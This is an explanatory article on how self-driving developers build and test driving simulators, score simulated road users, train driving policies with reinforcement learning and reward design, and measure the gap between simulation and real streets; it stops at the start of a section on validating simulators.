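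Waymo's example scenes include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, an elephant in the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac. Flooding is a realistic case, since Waymo's cars have encountered flooded roads in service. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Long scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow lane, take more computation and are harder to keep stable. Waymo therefore made a more efficient version for them, whose demonstrations include a drive up a steep street past motorcyclists.

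Waymo says that purely reconstructive methods such as Gaussian splatting break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its own model stays realistic and consistent. The limit on reconstruction follows from how those methods work, but Waymo supports the claim about its own model with demonstrations and no published error rates. A scene that looks convincing can still misplace the kerb by 30 centimetres, which matters when a car is squeezing past a van. Waymo could test for such errors by recording the same street along two different routes, generating the second from the first, and comparing the generated lidar data with the real data. This check is impossible for a tornado or an elephant if the fleet has never recorded one, yet Waymo presents scenes like these as a main advantage of the model.

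A Waymo spokeswoman told the trade publication TTNews that the model "can simulate virtually any scene" and that simulation is only one of the tools Waymo uses to validate safety. She declined to say whether the company had simulated stopped school buses or mass power outages, both of which had caused it trouble in service, according to *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

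TTNews reports that Wayve has also announced a world model that generates synthetic driving data, and that Tesla has said it built a similar simulator. Nvidia, which sells chips and AI models to developers of self-driving cars, has partnered with Uber to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving data for training and validation. A world model can generate more scenes, but it needs real recordings like these to learn what is normal.

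Wayve had already published a paper on one such model, GAIA-1, in 2023. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues place it among simulators that generate future video, and observe that such work focuses on the quality or control of the output and often treats road users' behaviour separately. A simulator for driving policies therefore needs both realistic images and realistic behaviour, and good images are not evidence that a cyclist in them behaves as a real one would.

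### Scoring simulated road users

The main public test of simulated behaviour is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which represents road users as boxes instead of generating images. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement for each of 44,920 test scenes. For each scene they submit 32 simulated versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users. The simulated traffic must take account of the changing scene ten times a second. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the official description of the challenge, the traffic model must also be separate from the self-driving car's model, so that a developer could put in a new driving policy.

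Only one real future exists for each scene, and many others would have been reasonable. The scoring program therefore measures how probable the recorded future is according to the 32 simulated ones. For each road user and each measure, such as speed, it sorts the simulated values into a histogram. It then looks up the proportion that fall in the same bin as the recorded value. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score as

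*M* = Σⱼ *wⱼmⱼ*,  with *mⱼ* = [Π *p̂ⱼ*(*k*\*)]^(1/|*V*|)

where *k*\* is the bin that holds the recorded value, *p̂ⱼ*(*k*\*) is the simulated share in that bin, and *V* is the set of road users and moments to compare. The weights *wⱼ* add up to 1. If a cyclist collides with something in two of the 32 futures but not in the recording, her collision term is 30/32, or about 0.94.

The table gives the ten measures, their 2025 weights, and the results of SMART-R1, a version of SMART from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025). The last column is the weight multiplied by the distance between SMART-R1's result and a perfect 1.

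| Measure | Weight | SMART-R1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 | 0.031 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 | 0.030 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.522 | 0.024 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.661 | 0.017 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.392 | 0.061 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 | 0.007 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 | 0.017 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.955 | 0.011 |
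| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 | 0.016 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 | 0.001 |

SMART-R1 scores 0.7858 in total. Nearly half of the shortfall from 1 comes from the four measures of motion, and collisions account for only 0.007 points. No simulator can reach 1 in practice, because the histogram pools values from different moments, so a car that speeds up over eight seconds spreads its values across several bins. Montali and colleagues found that even a copy of the recorded future scored only 0.722 on the 2023 version of the metric, which used different weights. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that cars that keep a constant velocity score 0.3985 on the 2025 version. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, an older traffic simulator with hand-written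 rules.

The leading results are nearly tied. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list AutoWorld at 0.7865, DecompGAIL at 0.7864, SMART-R1 at 0.7858 and RLFTSim at 0.7857. Ahmadi and colleagues give RLFTSim 0.7867, but they assumed perfect behaviour at traffic lights for every model to include older entries. They also report a standard error of about 0.0003 for their validation scores, which is larger than the gap between the first two systems. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard is still open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*.

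SMART-R1 and RLFTSim both used the metric as a training reward, so their scores partly reflect optimization for that metric. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be levelling off because of weaknesses in the metric as well as because simulators are approaching their limit.

A high score is weak evidence about rare dangers, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a scene contains one other car, which in reality would crash one time in a thousand. Let *q* be the share of simulated futures in which it crashes. The recording will show no crash with probability 0.999, and the collision term is then 1 − *q*. Otherwise the term is *q*. The expected value is

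0.999(1 − *q*) + 0.001*q* = 0.999 − 0.998*q*

which is highest when *q* is zero. A simulator with the correct crash rate would average 0.998, slightly less than one in which crashes never happen. The official score combines several road users in each scene, but 32 futures are still too few to represent a one-in-a-thousand event reliably.

Montali and colleagues say that the recordings also contain few examples of unusual and dangerous driving. Several entrants designed their systems to minimise collisions, which the researchers compare to trimming the tail of the distribution, since some real drivers are distracted. A driving policy tested among unusually careful simulated road users will seem safer than it is.

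A model with a higher realism score can also collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score of the models compared, 0.755, but collided more often than the study's own policies. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained their simulator to avoid collisions and stay on the road, without using the realism metric, its realism score fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. Errors in the recordings can also cause safer driving to score lower. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A simulated driver that avoided the edge scored much lower. The researchers found such cases in about 6% of the validation scenes they reviewed by hand, using the metric from before its 2025 revision.

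The official score also covers only the road users that the benchmark selects. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a second test that checks whether any moving road user collides, leaves the road or breaks traffic rules. In the official challenge, each entrant simulates the self-driving car as well as the other road users, so those road users never have to respond to an unfamiliar driving policy. The challenge also leaves out anyone who comes into view after the simulation begins, such as a pedestrian hidden behind the double-parked van at the start.

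## Reinforcement learning inside the simulator

A policy trained only to copy human drivers gets no explicit signal that a collision is worse than a slow start. Reinforcement learning adds that signal through the reward. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in its inner loop but gives few details, so the best evidence comes from research papers.

### Observation, action, reward, update

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) presents NOMAD, a method for adapting a driving policy to a city it wasn't trained in. Ten times a second, each simulated car receives an observation of its own speed and goal, other vehicles within 100 metres, and the nearby lanes and road edges. The policy chooses an action, a small change in position and heading. The simulator then moves every car and gives each one a reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal,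 −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. The run ends after nine seconds.

Suppose the goal is a point 40 metres beyond the double-parked van. A car that waits behind the van for the full nine seconds earns nothing. A car that passes safely earns 1, but only at the end, so the training program has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. It starts by adding up the rewards that follow each action:

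*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*rₜ*₊₁ + γ²*rₜ*₊₂ + …

Here *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. NOMAD uses γ = 0.99, so a reward five seconds away counts for 61% of its value.

A second network learns to predict this total from the observation. Researchers call it a critic, but it only estimates future reward and is different from Waymo's Critic. The advantage, *A*, is how well an action turned out minus what the critic predicted. If the critic predicted 0.4 for a car behind the van and pulling out led to 0.6, the advantage is 0.2, and the update should make pulling out more likely in similar scenes.

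### Proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are the two dominant update methods in recent research on motion planning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025). PPO is popular because its updates are stable and it is simple to implement, while SAC makes better use of each piece of experience.

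PPO alternates between driving and learning. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how simulators run hundreds or thousands of scenes at once to fill a store of experience, and update the policy only once it is full. NOMAD's store holds 131,072 steps. The program trains on these steps four times, then collects new ones with the updated policy. A full training run of a billion steps takes about 7,600 of these rounds.

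A large update based on one batch of experience could ruin a policy that was driving well, so PPO limits how much each round can gain from changing an action's probability. It maximises

*J*_PPO(θ) = E[min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)*A*)],  with ρ = π_θ(*a*|*o*)/π_old(*a*|*o*)

E means the average over the stored steps, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the data were collected. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ with the nearest end of that range. NOMAD sets δ to 0.2.

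If the old policy pulled out 10% of the time and the advantage is positive, the objective rises until that probability reaches 12%, then levels off. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls, and levels off at 8%. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it can still correct an update that went the wrong way. If a bad action's probability has risen to 15%, for example, the unclipped term applies, and the objective still improves as the probability comes back down.

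### Staying close to human driving

A policy can earn a high reward by driving in ways no human would. NOMAD discourages this with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training starts from a policy π⁰ cloned from human driving, and the full objective is

*J*(θ) = *J*_PPO(θ) − λ × average of *D*(π⁰ ‖ π_θ),  with *D*(π⁰ ‖ π_θ) = Σₐ π⁰(*a*|*o*) log[π⁰(*a*|*o*)/π_θ(*a*|*o*)]

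The average runs over the observations that the new policy encounters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the cloned policy waits behind the van 70% of the time and passes it 30% of the time. A new policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.08. One that passes 99% of the time has a divergence of 2.6, because it almost never waits. The penalty is therefore small for moderate changes and large when the new policy nearly stops doing something that human drivers often did.

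Wang and colleagues use λ = 0.08. When they tried larger values, the cars drove more like people but reached their goals less often, and smaller values had the opposite effect. The penalty can only preserve what the cloned policy learned, so it does not protect cyclists if that policy handles them badly.

### Adding rewards to imitation on San Francisco streets

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo and Google ran an early large test of the combination in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They asked whether rewards help most in difficult scenes, where human examples are scarce. To find those scenes, they trained a model to predict which segments would produce a collision or near-miss when one of Waymo's planners drove them in simulation.

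BC-SAC adds an imitation term to SAC instead of using PPO with a KL penalty. Its reward contains only safety terms. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and loses more as it gets closer. It earns nothing for making progress, because the researchers relied on imitation to teach it to drive normally.

The table compares four methods, all trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver, over all the test scenes.

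| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the next best method. In one example, the policy trained by closed-loop imitation hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. Across all scenes, however, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The evidence for adding RL therefore comes from the rare, difficult scenes.

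The combined policy also drove less far than the imitation policies, which may explain some of its safety. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving worse.

All the other road users in this study were replayed recordings. The researchers classified a sample of failures from each policy. In 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, a replayed road user hit a car that had left its recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Replay therefore probably exaggerated the combined policy's failure rate.

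### Self-play without human recordings

In self-play, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, so every road user reacts to the others and the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, describes self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each of 38,400 simultaneous worlds. The full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

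The simulator placed road users at random on eight artificial maps, which it stretched and flipped for variety, and gave each one a series of points to reach. It used no recorded driving. The reward combined progress towards these points with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and harsh movements. Each road user had its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy could observe the weights of the road user it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers whose intentions it didn't know.

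A competent policy learns little from most moments of driving, because the critic already predicts their outcomes correctly. Gigaflow discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This directed training towards unusual situations without anyone labelling them.

The researchers then tested the policy in three public simulators, with no further training. They report that it outscored the best earlier system on each, although those systems had been designed or trained for that test. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault, and attributed the rest to flaws in the test, such as scenes that began with two road users overlapping. They published videos of the failures, so others can check these judgements.

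In a longer test among copies of itself, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites far higher crash rates for human drivers, from one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's figure is evidence of consistency within the simulator but can't be compared with crash rates on the street, because every car in the test used the same network and the simulator supplied the positions that a real car would have to detect.

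Other teams have since tested how much of this depends on scale. *CaRL* (2025) used a thousandth of Gigaflow's training data and reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan, one of the three benchmarks, against Gigaflow's 93.8. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to deploy it. On the main CARLA benchmark, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, had less training experience, and had not been trained on CARLA's maps, so this wasn't a strict replication. It does show that following Gigaflow's published method doesn't reliably reproduce its results.

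In one of the Tartu failures, the policy pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved again. The same deadlock could easily occur beside a double-parked van. Human drivers resolve it through conventions, such as one of them backing up, but a policy trained among its own copies may never develop these conventions.

*SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, so it uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Even a little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a policy trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of test scenes with rule-following traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate to 16.8%, while adding three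 hours cut it only to 21.8%. Using more maps made a larger difference, and a policy trained on 10,000 maps with no human driving had a collision rate of 3.2%.

### From Boston to Singapore

NOMAD tests whether self-play on a map of a new city can replace recordings of human driving there. Wang and colleagues began with a policy cloned from 3,200 recorded scenes in Boston. They then placed simulated cars on maps of Singapore at plausible speeds and densities, and trained the policy by self-play with the KL penalty. Training for a billion steps took 72 GPU-hours.

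The Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of recorded Singapore scenes before this training, and the best versions did so in 87% to 94% afterwards, depending on how the researchers balanced success against realism. The realism score, based on the metric from Waymo's challenge for simulated road users, rose from 0.68 to between 0.76 and 0.77. A policy trained directly on 3,200 Singapore scenes by imitation succeeded 55% of the time, although imitation usually needs far more data.

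The Boston policy struggled in Singapore mainly because of the shape of the roads. Singapore drives on the left, but when Wang and colleagues gave the policy a mirror image of the Singapore map, success rose by less than two percentage points. In a separate breakdown of failures, self-play on Singapore's map cut runs that failed after the car left the road from 36.0% to 0.9% of all runs, and failures that involved a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%. Self-play on Boston roads helped much less, so practice on the new city's own map was important.

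The human starting point mattered too. Without the cloned starting policy and the KL penalty, self-play in Singapore eventually reached 99% success, but realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70. Because both were removed together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

A run counts as a success if the car gets within two metres of its goal in nine seconds. A collision doesn't end the run, so a car can hit something and still succeed. The 0.7% above includes only collisions in runs that failed. The researchers also made minor use of Singapore's recordings in training, to estimate traffic density and fill in missing speed limits.

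The biggest limitation for San Francisco is that the simulated streets were so empty. The typical training scene had four vehicles, all moving and about 124 metres apart. The recorded test scenes typically had three, spaced 27 metres apart, and half of them were stationary. The maps also didn't show where people park along the kerb, and the adapted policy sometimes drove too cautiously to pass rows of parked cars in time. Wang and colleagues present the method as a cheaper way to adapt a policy and say that it doesn't establish readiness for the road. The experiment supports using a map to teach a policy the layout of a new city, but it provides little evidence about learning to drive in that city's dense traffic.

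The policies in all these studies receive positions and speeds, not camera images. RAD, a system published in 2025, instead uses RL with images of streets reconstructed by Gaussian splatting. Trial and error can easily take the car into gaps in the reconstruction, and a policy could learn to react to image flaws that would never appear on a real street.

### What a collision should cost

The reward determines which risks are worth taking, and a short calculation can reveal whether its weights are sensible. Take NOMAD's rewards and suppose that a car behind the van has two options. It can stand still and earn 0, or it can try to pass, with a probability *p* of reaching the goal and 1 − *p* of a collision. The expected reward for trying is

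*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 0.75 = 1.75*p* − 0.75

This is positive when *p* is greater than 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. On the reward alone, passing is better than standing still even if the risk of a collision is as high as 57%.

With a collision penalty of *C* instead of 0.75, the car should try when *p* is greater than *C*/(1 + *C*), so the highest acceptable collision risk is 1/(1 + *C*).

| Collision penalty | Success needed | Highest acceptable collision risk |
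|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43% | 57% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Discounting changes the threshold because the goal and the collision come at different times. If the car would reach the goal after five seconds but collide after two, the discounted values are 0.61 and −0.61, and the acceptable risk falls to about 50%. The calculation also assumes one penalty per collision, but NOMAD's formula applies the penalty at each step, so a car that stays in contact with another for half a second could lose 3.75 points. A car that clips another for a single step and still reaches its goal earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, more than it would get for waiting.

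The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards human driving, in which collisions are very rare. The penalty can't easily be converted into reward points, because the training program rescales the advantages before applying PPO. It may be responsible for much of the cars' safety, and if so, training with the same reward but without the penalty would produce more dangerous driving.

Instead of standing still, the car can usually wait a moment and then pass safely. With γ = 0.99, a one-second delay reduces the value of the goal by 9.6%. If *q* is the risk of a collision in going now, and a collision would happen at about the same time as reaching the goal, going now is better when 1 − 1.75*q* is greater than 0.904, which means when *q* is below about 5.5%. A policy that maximised this reward would therefore take a one-in-twenty chance of a collision to save a second, which no company could permit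 on a real street.

### Why a very large penalty also fails

Raising the collision penalty can make the policy too cautious, because every manoeuvre carries some risk that the policy can't remove. Suppose that pulling out round the van leads to a collision one time in 10,000 however well the car drives. With a penalty of 100,000, the expected reward is about −9 for the attempt and 0 for standing still, so the best policy under that reward is to stay behind the van indefinitely.

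Faults in the simulator make this worse. If simulated traffic runs into a careful car in 10% of attempts, any penalty above 9 makes standing still the better choice. The policy also has to learn from early attempts, when it drives badly. If half of them end in a collision and the penalty is 100, the average attempt scores −49.5, so the policy may learn to stand still before it discovers how to pass safely.

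Lu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. They penalized their RL-only policies for danger but did not reward them for progress, and the policies covered only 71% to 78% of the distance human drivers did. In one example, the car slowed in the middle of an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. Excessive caution can cause collisions, and a reward that ignores progress gives the policy little reason to keep moving with the traffic.

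Developers can add a modest reward for progress, make the collision penalty depend on severity, or treat safety as a separate limit that the policy may not break to go faster. Sisask and colleagues increase the penalty with speed, so that it is twice as large at 10 metres a second as at a standstill. At the highest penalty they use, a car at that speed loses 2 points for a collision and gains 0.25 for reaching its next waypoint. Trying to reach that waypoint therefore raises the expected reward as long as the risk of collision is below about 11%, which is still far too high a risk for a street.

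### Looking for loopholes

The break-even calculation is one of several checks that Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Two others are to look for ways to earn reward without driving well, and to look for things people care about that the reward leaves out. The Tartu policies failed both of these checks.

In the Tartu simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car lost points for crossing it. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so one policy learned to swerve into that lane and enter the intersection without a penalty. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations on the CARLA benchmark and attributed about 16% of them to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the intersection, whereas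 the training reward penalised only crossing the line on red.

The reward also contained no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map of Tartu didn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, 62% happened when the car didn't have to give way to anyone. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Self-play had taught the policy to avoid most conflicts, but to learn a rule that applies even at an empty intersection, the policy needs that rule in its reward or in the human driving it copies.

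Test scores can have the same gaps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations, strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so running a red light can raise a car's score. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. A developer who used nuPlan's score as a reward could train a policy to run red lights, and testing it on nuPlan would not reveal the fault.

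## Measuring the gap between the simulator and the street

When a policy passes the double-parked van in simulation but fails to on the street, developers have to find out which part of the simulation was wrong. *Sim2Signal* (Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides the sim-to-real gap into observation, action, transition and reward gaps.

### The four parts on a city street

The observation gap is the difference between what the policy senses in the simulator and what it senses on the street. Low sun can wash out a camera's view of a traffic light, a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian, and spray from a wet road can add false points to lidar data. A simulator that gives the policy a complete list of objects reproduces none of these effects.

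The action gap is the difference between how a simulated car and a real one move in response to the same command. Real brakes and steering take time to respond, and wet tyres grip less than dry ones. Suppose a simulator leaves out a delay of 0.1 seconds. At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres a second, a real car travels 1.1 metres before the command takes effect, so it stops 1.1 metres closer to the van than in simulation. If the car is heading towards the cyclist's path at an angle of 10 degrees, it moves 19 centimetres further sideways during the delay.

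Hills can cause larger errors. If a brake setting slows the car by 3 metres per second squared on a level road, gravity cancels 1.9 of that on a 20% downhill gradient, and the stopping distance from 25 mph grows from 21 metres to 58. A speed controller would normally detect the shortfall and brake harder, but a simulator with flat streets can't show whether it does so in time.

The transition gap is the difference between how the simulated world and the real one respond to the car's actions. When the car pulls out around a van, a simulated oncoming driver may always slow down, while a real one may speed up to get through first.

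The reward gap is the difference between what the training rewards and what people want. A reward that counts only collisions and progress gives the same score for blocking a fire engine for thirty seconds as for waiting behind a van for thirty seconds. Better graphics or physics would not correct this, because the simulator could reproduce the street exactly and still give the wrong score.

### From CARLA to a full-size van

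Few academic driving policies are tested far enough outside simulation to measure the whole gap. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers on reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and reports that the "overwhelming majority" were tested only in simulation. It gives no exact count and can't show what companies test privately. Many of the simulated tests also ignored errors in steering and braking, or used road users who all behaved alike.

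In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator and then let it drive a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, with no reinforcement learning on real driving. They spent about 30 minutes calibrating the van and five minutes recording the route.

The policy takes as input an overhead map of the vehicle's surroundings, with separate layers for features such as the road, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. CARLA can supply a perfect map, but a real van has to build one from sensor data. A module called the Geometric Observation Bridge labels the objects and surfaces in the front camera's image, then projects the labels onto the ground. This addresses the observation gap because the policy receives the same kind of map in simulation and on real streets, so it never has to process real colours and textures.

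The camera-based maps are crude. In a comparison on 200 CARLA images, their road area overlapped the true road area by only 35%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. For vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 1%. The projection also assumes flat ground. With the van's camera 1.7 metres up, an object 10 metres away would appear about 14 metres away if the road started to climb at 5% just ahead of the van, which is a serious error for a car in a hilly city like San Francisco.

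A second module, Physics-Aware Action Mapping, deals with the action gap. Instead of commanding the steering and pedals directly, the policy chooses a curvature κ and a speed. Software for the particular vehicle then computes the angle of the front wheels:

δ = arctan(*L*κ)

where *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. This distance is 2.875 metres in the simulated car and 3.67 metres in the van. To follow a curve with a radius of 20 metres, the simulated car turns its wheels 8.2 degrees and the van needs 10.4. If the van used the simulated car's angle, it would follow a curve with a radius of 25.5 metres and run wide.

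Changing the map and the controls at once made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues trained the policy for a million steps with the new controls and perfect maps, then for half a million more with camera-based maps.

Two policies drove the van in tests, with 20 trials each per task. Both had learned from rewards computed partly by a vision-language model, but neither used that model while driving. VLM-RL's reward was based on how closely single images matched phrases such as "clear road" or "collision". DriveVLM-RL's reward also used a larger model, which processed several images in sequence when a hazard appeared.

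| Task | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing an obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In one published example, a parked vehicle partly blocked the lane, much like the double-parked van. VLM-RL slowed down but kept heading towards it until the safety driver took over. Both policies used the same two modules, so the difference can't come from those. The reward is the most likely cause, but the simulation results for each adapted policy come from a single training run, so luck in training may have contributed.

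The trials all took place on one day, on easy roads. The van drove at no more than 15 km/h on straight or gently curving single-lane stretches. At 15 km/h, it travels only 0.4 metres during a 0.1-second delay. The van's safety software could also brake for a nearby obstacle, so the trials tested the learned policy and that software together.

In CARLA's denser traffic, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 57% of routes with its original maps and controls. Success fell to 37% with the new controls, and to 27% when camera-based maps also replaced the original ones. The original policy scored 20% when it received camera-based maps with no adaptation. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so the difference between 27% and 20% is about two routes. In CARLA towns where it had not trained, the policy succeeded at most 10% of the time, with or without the new modules.

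Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much reward the policy can lose on the way from simulator to street:

real reward ≥ simulated reward − *C*₁ε_seg − *C*₂ε_pid − *C*₃*d*/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_seg is the error in labelling images, ε_pid is the error in following the commanded path and speed, and *d* is the remaining difference between the maps in training and those on the street. The formula shows which errors to reduce, but it guarantees little. Even without *C*₃, the last term multiplies *d* by 2,500 at the paper's discount of γ = 0.98. With the paper's value of *C*₃, a difference of 2% would allow the total reward to fall from the best possible to the worst. The formula also has no term for other drivers who behave differently from simulated ones.

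### Testing each gap separately

In a street trial, all four gaps occur at once. Rafi and colleagues study them separately, using software that controls traffic lights instead of cars. They train a controller in one simulator and then test it in a second one that stands in for the real world. Because they control both simulators, they can introduce a single fault, such as a broken detector, and measure how much longer drivers' journeys become. They tested 18 methods of reducing these delays, using road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China.

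Delay hurt performance the most, but it was also the easiest gap to reduce. The traffic lights changed 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's command, which is two to six of its decision steps. The best methods predicted the traffic at the time the command would take effect and chose the command to suit it. A controller that trained with the delay but still acted on the current traffic recovered much less of the lost performance.

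The other gaps were harder to reduce. For faulty sensors, the best method estimated the true reading from the corrupted one, but when whole detectors failed, even the best method often made traffic worse than doing nothing. For changes in driver behaviour and weather, estimating the new conditions worked about as well as training across a range of them. For the reward gap, only a method that inferred the hidden goals from overall results improved on the unmodified controller. It had a built-in advantage, because it could keep the old controller if its new ones did worse.

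The approach to delay should carry over to cars, because the physics is simple. If a car is travelling at 11 metres per second and its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, software can move the car 1.1 metres forward in the policy's input and move other road users according to their own speeds. The policy then chooses an action for the moment when the brakes will respond. Testing one fault at a time is equally useful for cars. The most damaging gap probably won't always be the hardest to close.

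The ranking of the gaps probably doesn't carry over to driving in dense cities. A missing delay of 0.1 seconds is one decision step for a policy that acts ten times a second, far less than the delays in these tests. The tests mainly measured travel time, where a small error adds a few seconds, but a small error beside a cyclist can injure someone. The experiments also left out pedestrians, never combined different gaps, and used a simulator as the "real world".

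### Choosing a remedy

Domain randomization means training across many versions of the simulator. Before each run, the program draws a new set of conditions ξ, such as tyre grip, brake delay and sensor noise, and the policy learns to maximise its average reward over all of them:

max over θ of E_ξ[*J*(θ, ξ)]

Randomizing simulator conditions during training works best for conditions that developers can name and put limits on but can't know in advance, such as how slippery a street will be. But a policy that can't tell which condition it is in must always allow for the longest stopping distance or accept some risk. From 25 mph, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres, while one that can manage only 4 needs nearly 16. If the real value lies outside the training range, there is little reason to expect randomization to help.

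Calibration is better for things that stay fixed and are easy to measure. Engineers give the real car a series of commands, record its motion *x*_real, and adjust the simulator's settings ξ until the simulated car moves the same way:

min over ξ of Σₜ ‖*x*_real(*t*) − *x*_sim(*t*; ξ)‖²

A test of this kind took Huang and colleagues about ten minutes on the van. It can reveal a brake delay or a sluggish throttle, but not whether an oncoming driver will yield, and engineers have to repeat it when the vehicle changes. It makes sense to combine the two methods by measuring the average brake delay and then randomising over the small variation between cars.

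Fine-tuning on real logs means continuing to train a model on recordings from the street. It is most useful for behaviour that nobody can measure on a test track, such as how closely San Francisco cyclists pass a van. Developers can fine-tune the simulated road users, the perception software or the driving policy. The logs must contain the situations the model needs to learn. Fine-tuning a policy by imitation also brings back the compounding errors of behaviour cloning.

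Replacing pixels with object-level inputs removes differences in appearance between the simulator and the street. If a policy receives "cyclist, 8 metres ahead, 4 metres a second", the look of the simulated cyclist doesn't affect it. This helps when the simulator's images are poor but the car's perception software is good. However, any detection error now gives the policy false information, so the simulator also has to reproduce missed and misplaced objects.

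A policy that needs images can use image translation, in which a network redraws simulated images in the style of real ones, or the reverse. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes a system that learned to translate between simulated and real images while it learned to steer. It followed its lane on a real road for 3 km between interventions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) instead describes converting live camera images into the simulator's style before the policy receives them. Neither method makes the simulated drivers behave more realistically.

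### How to validate a simulator

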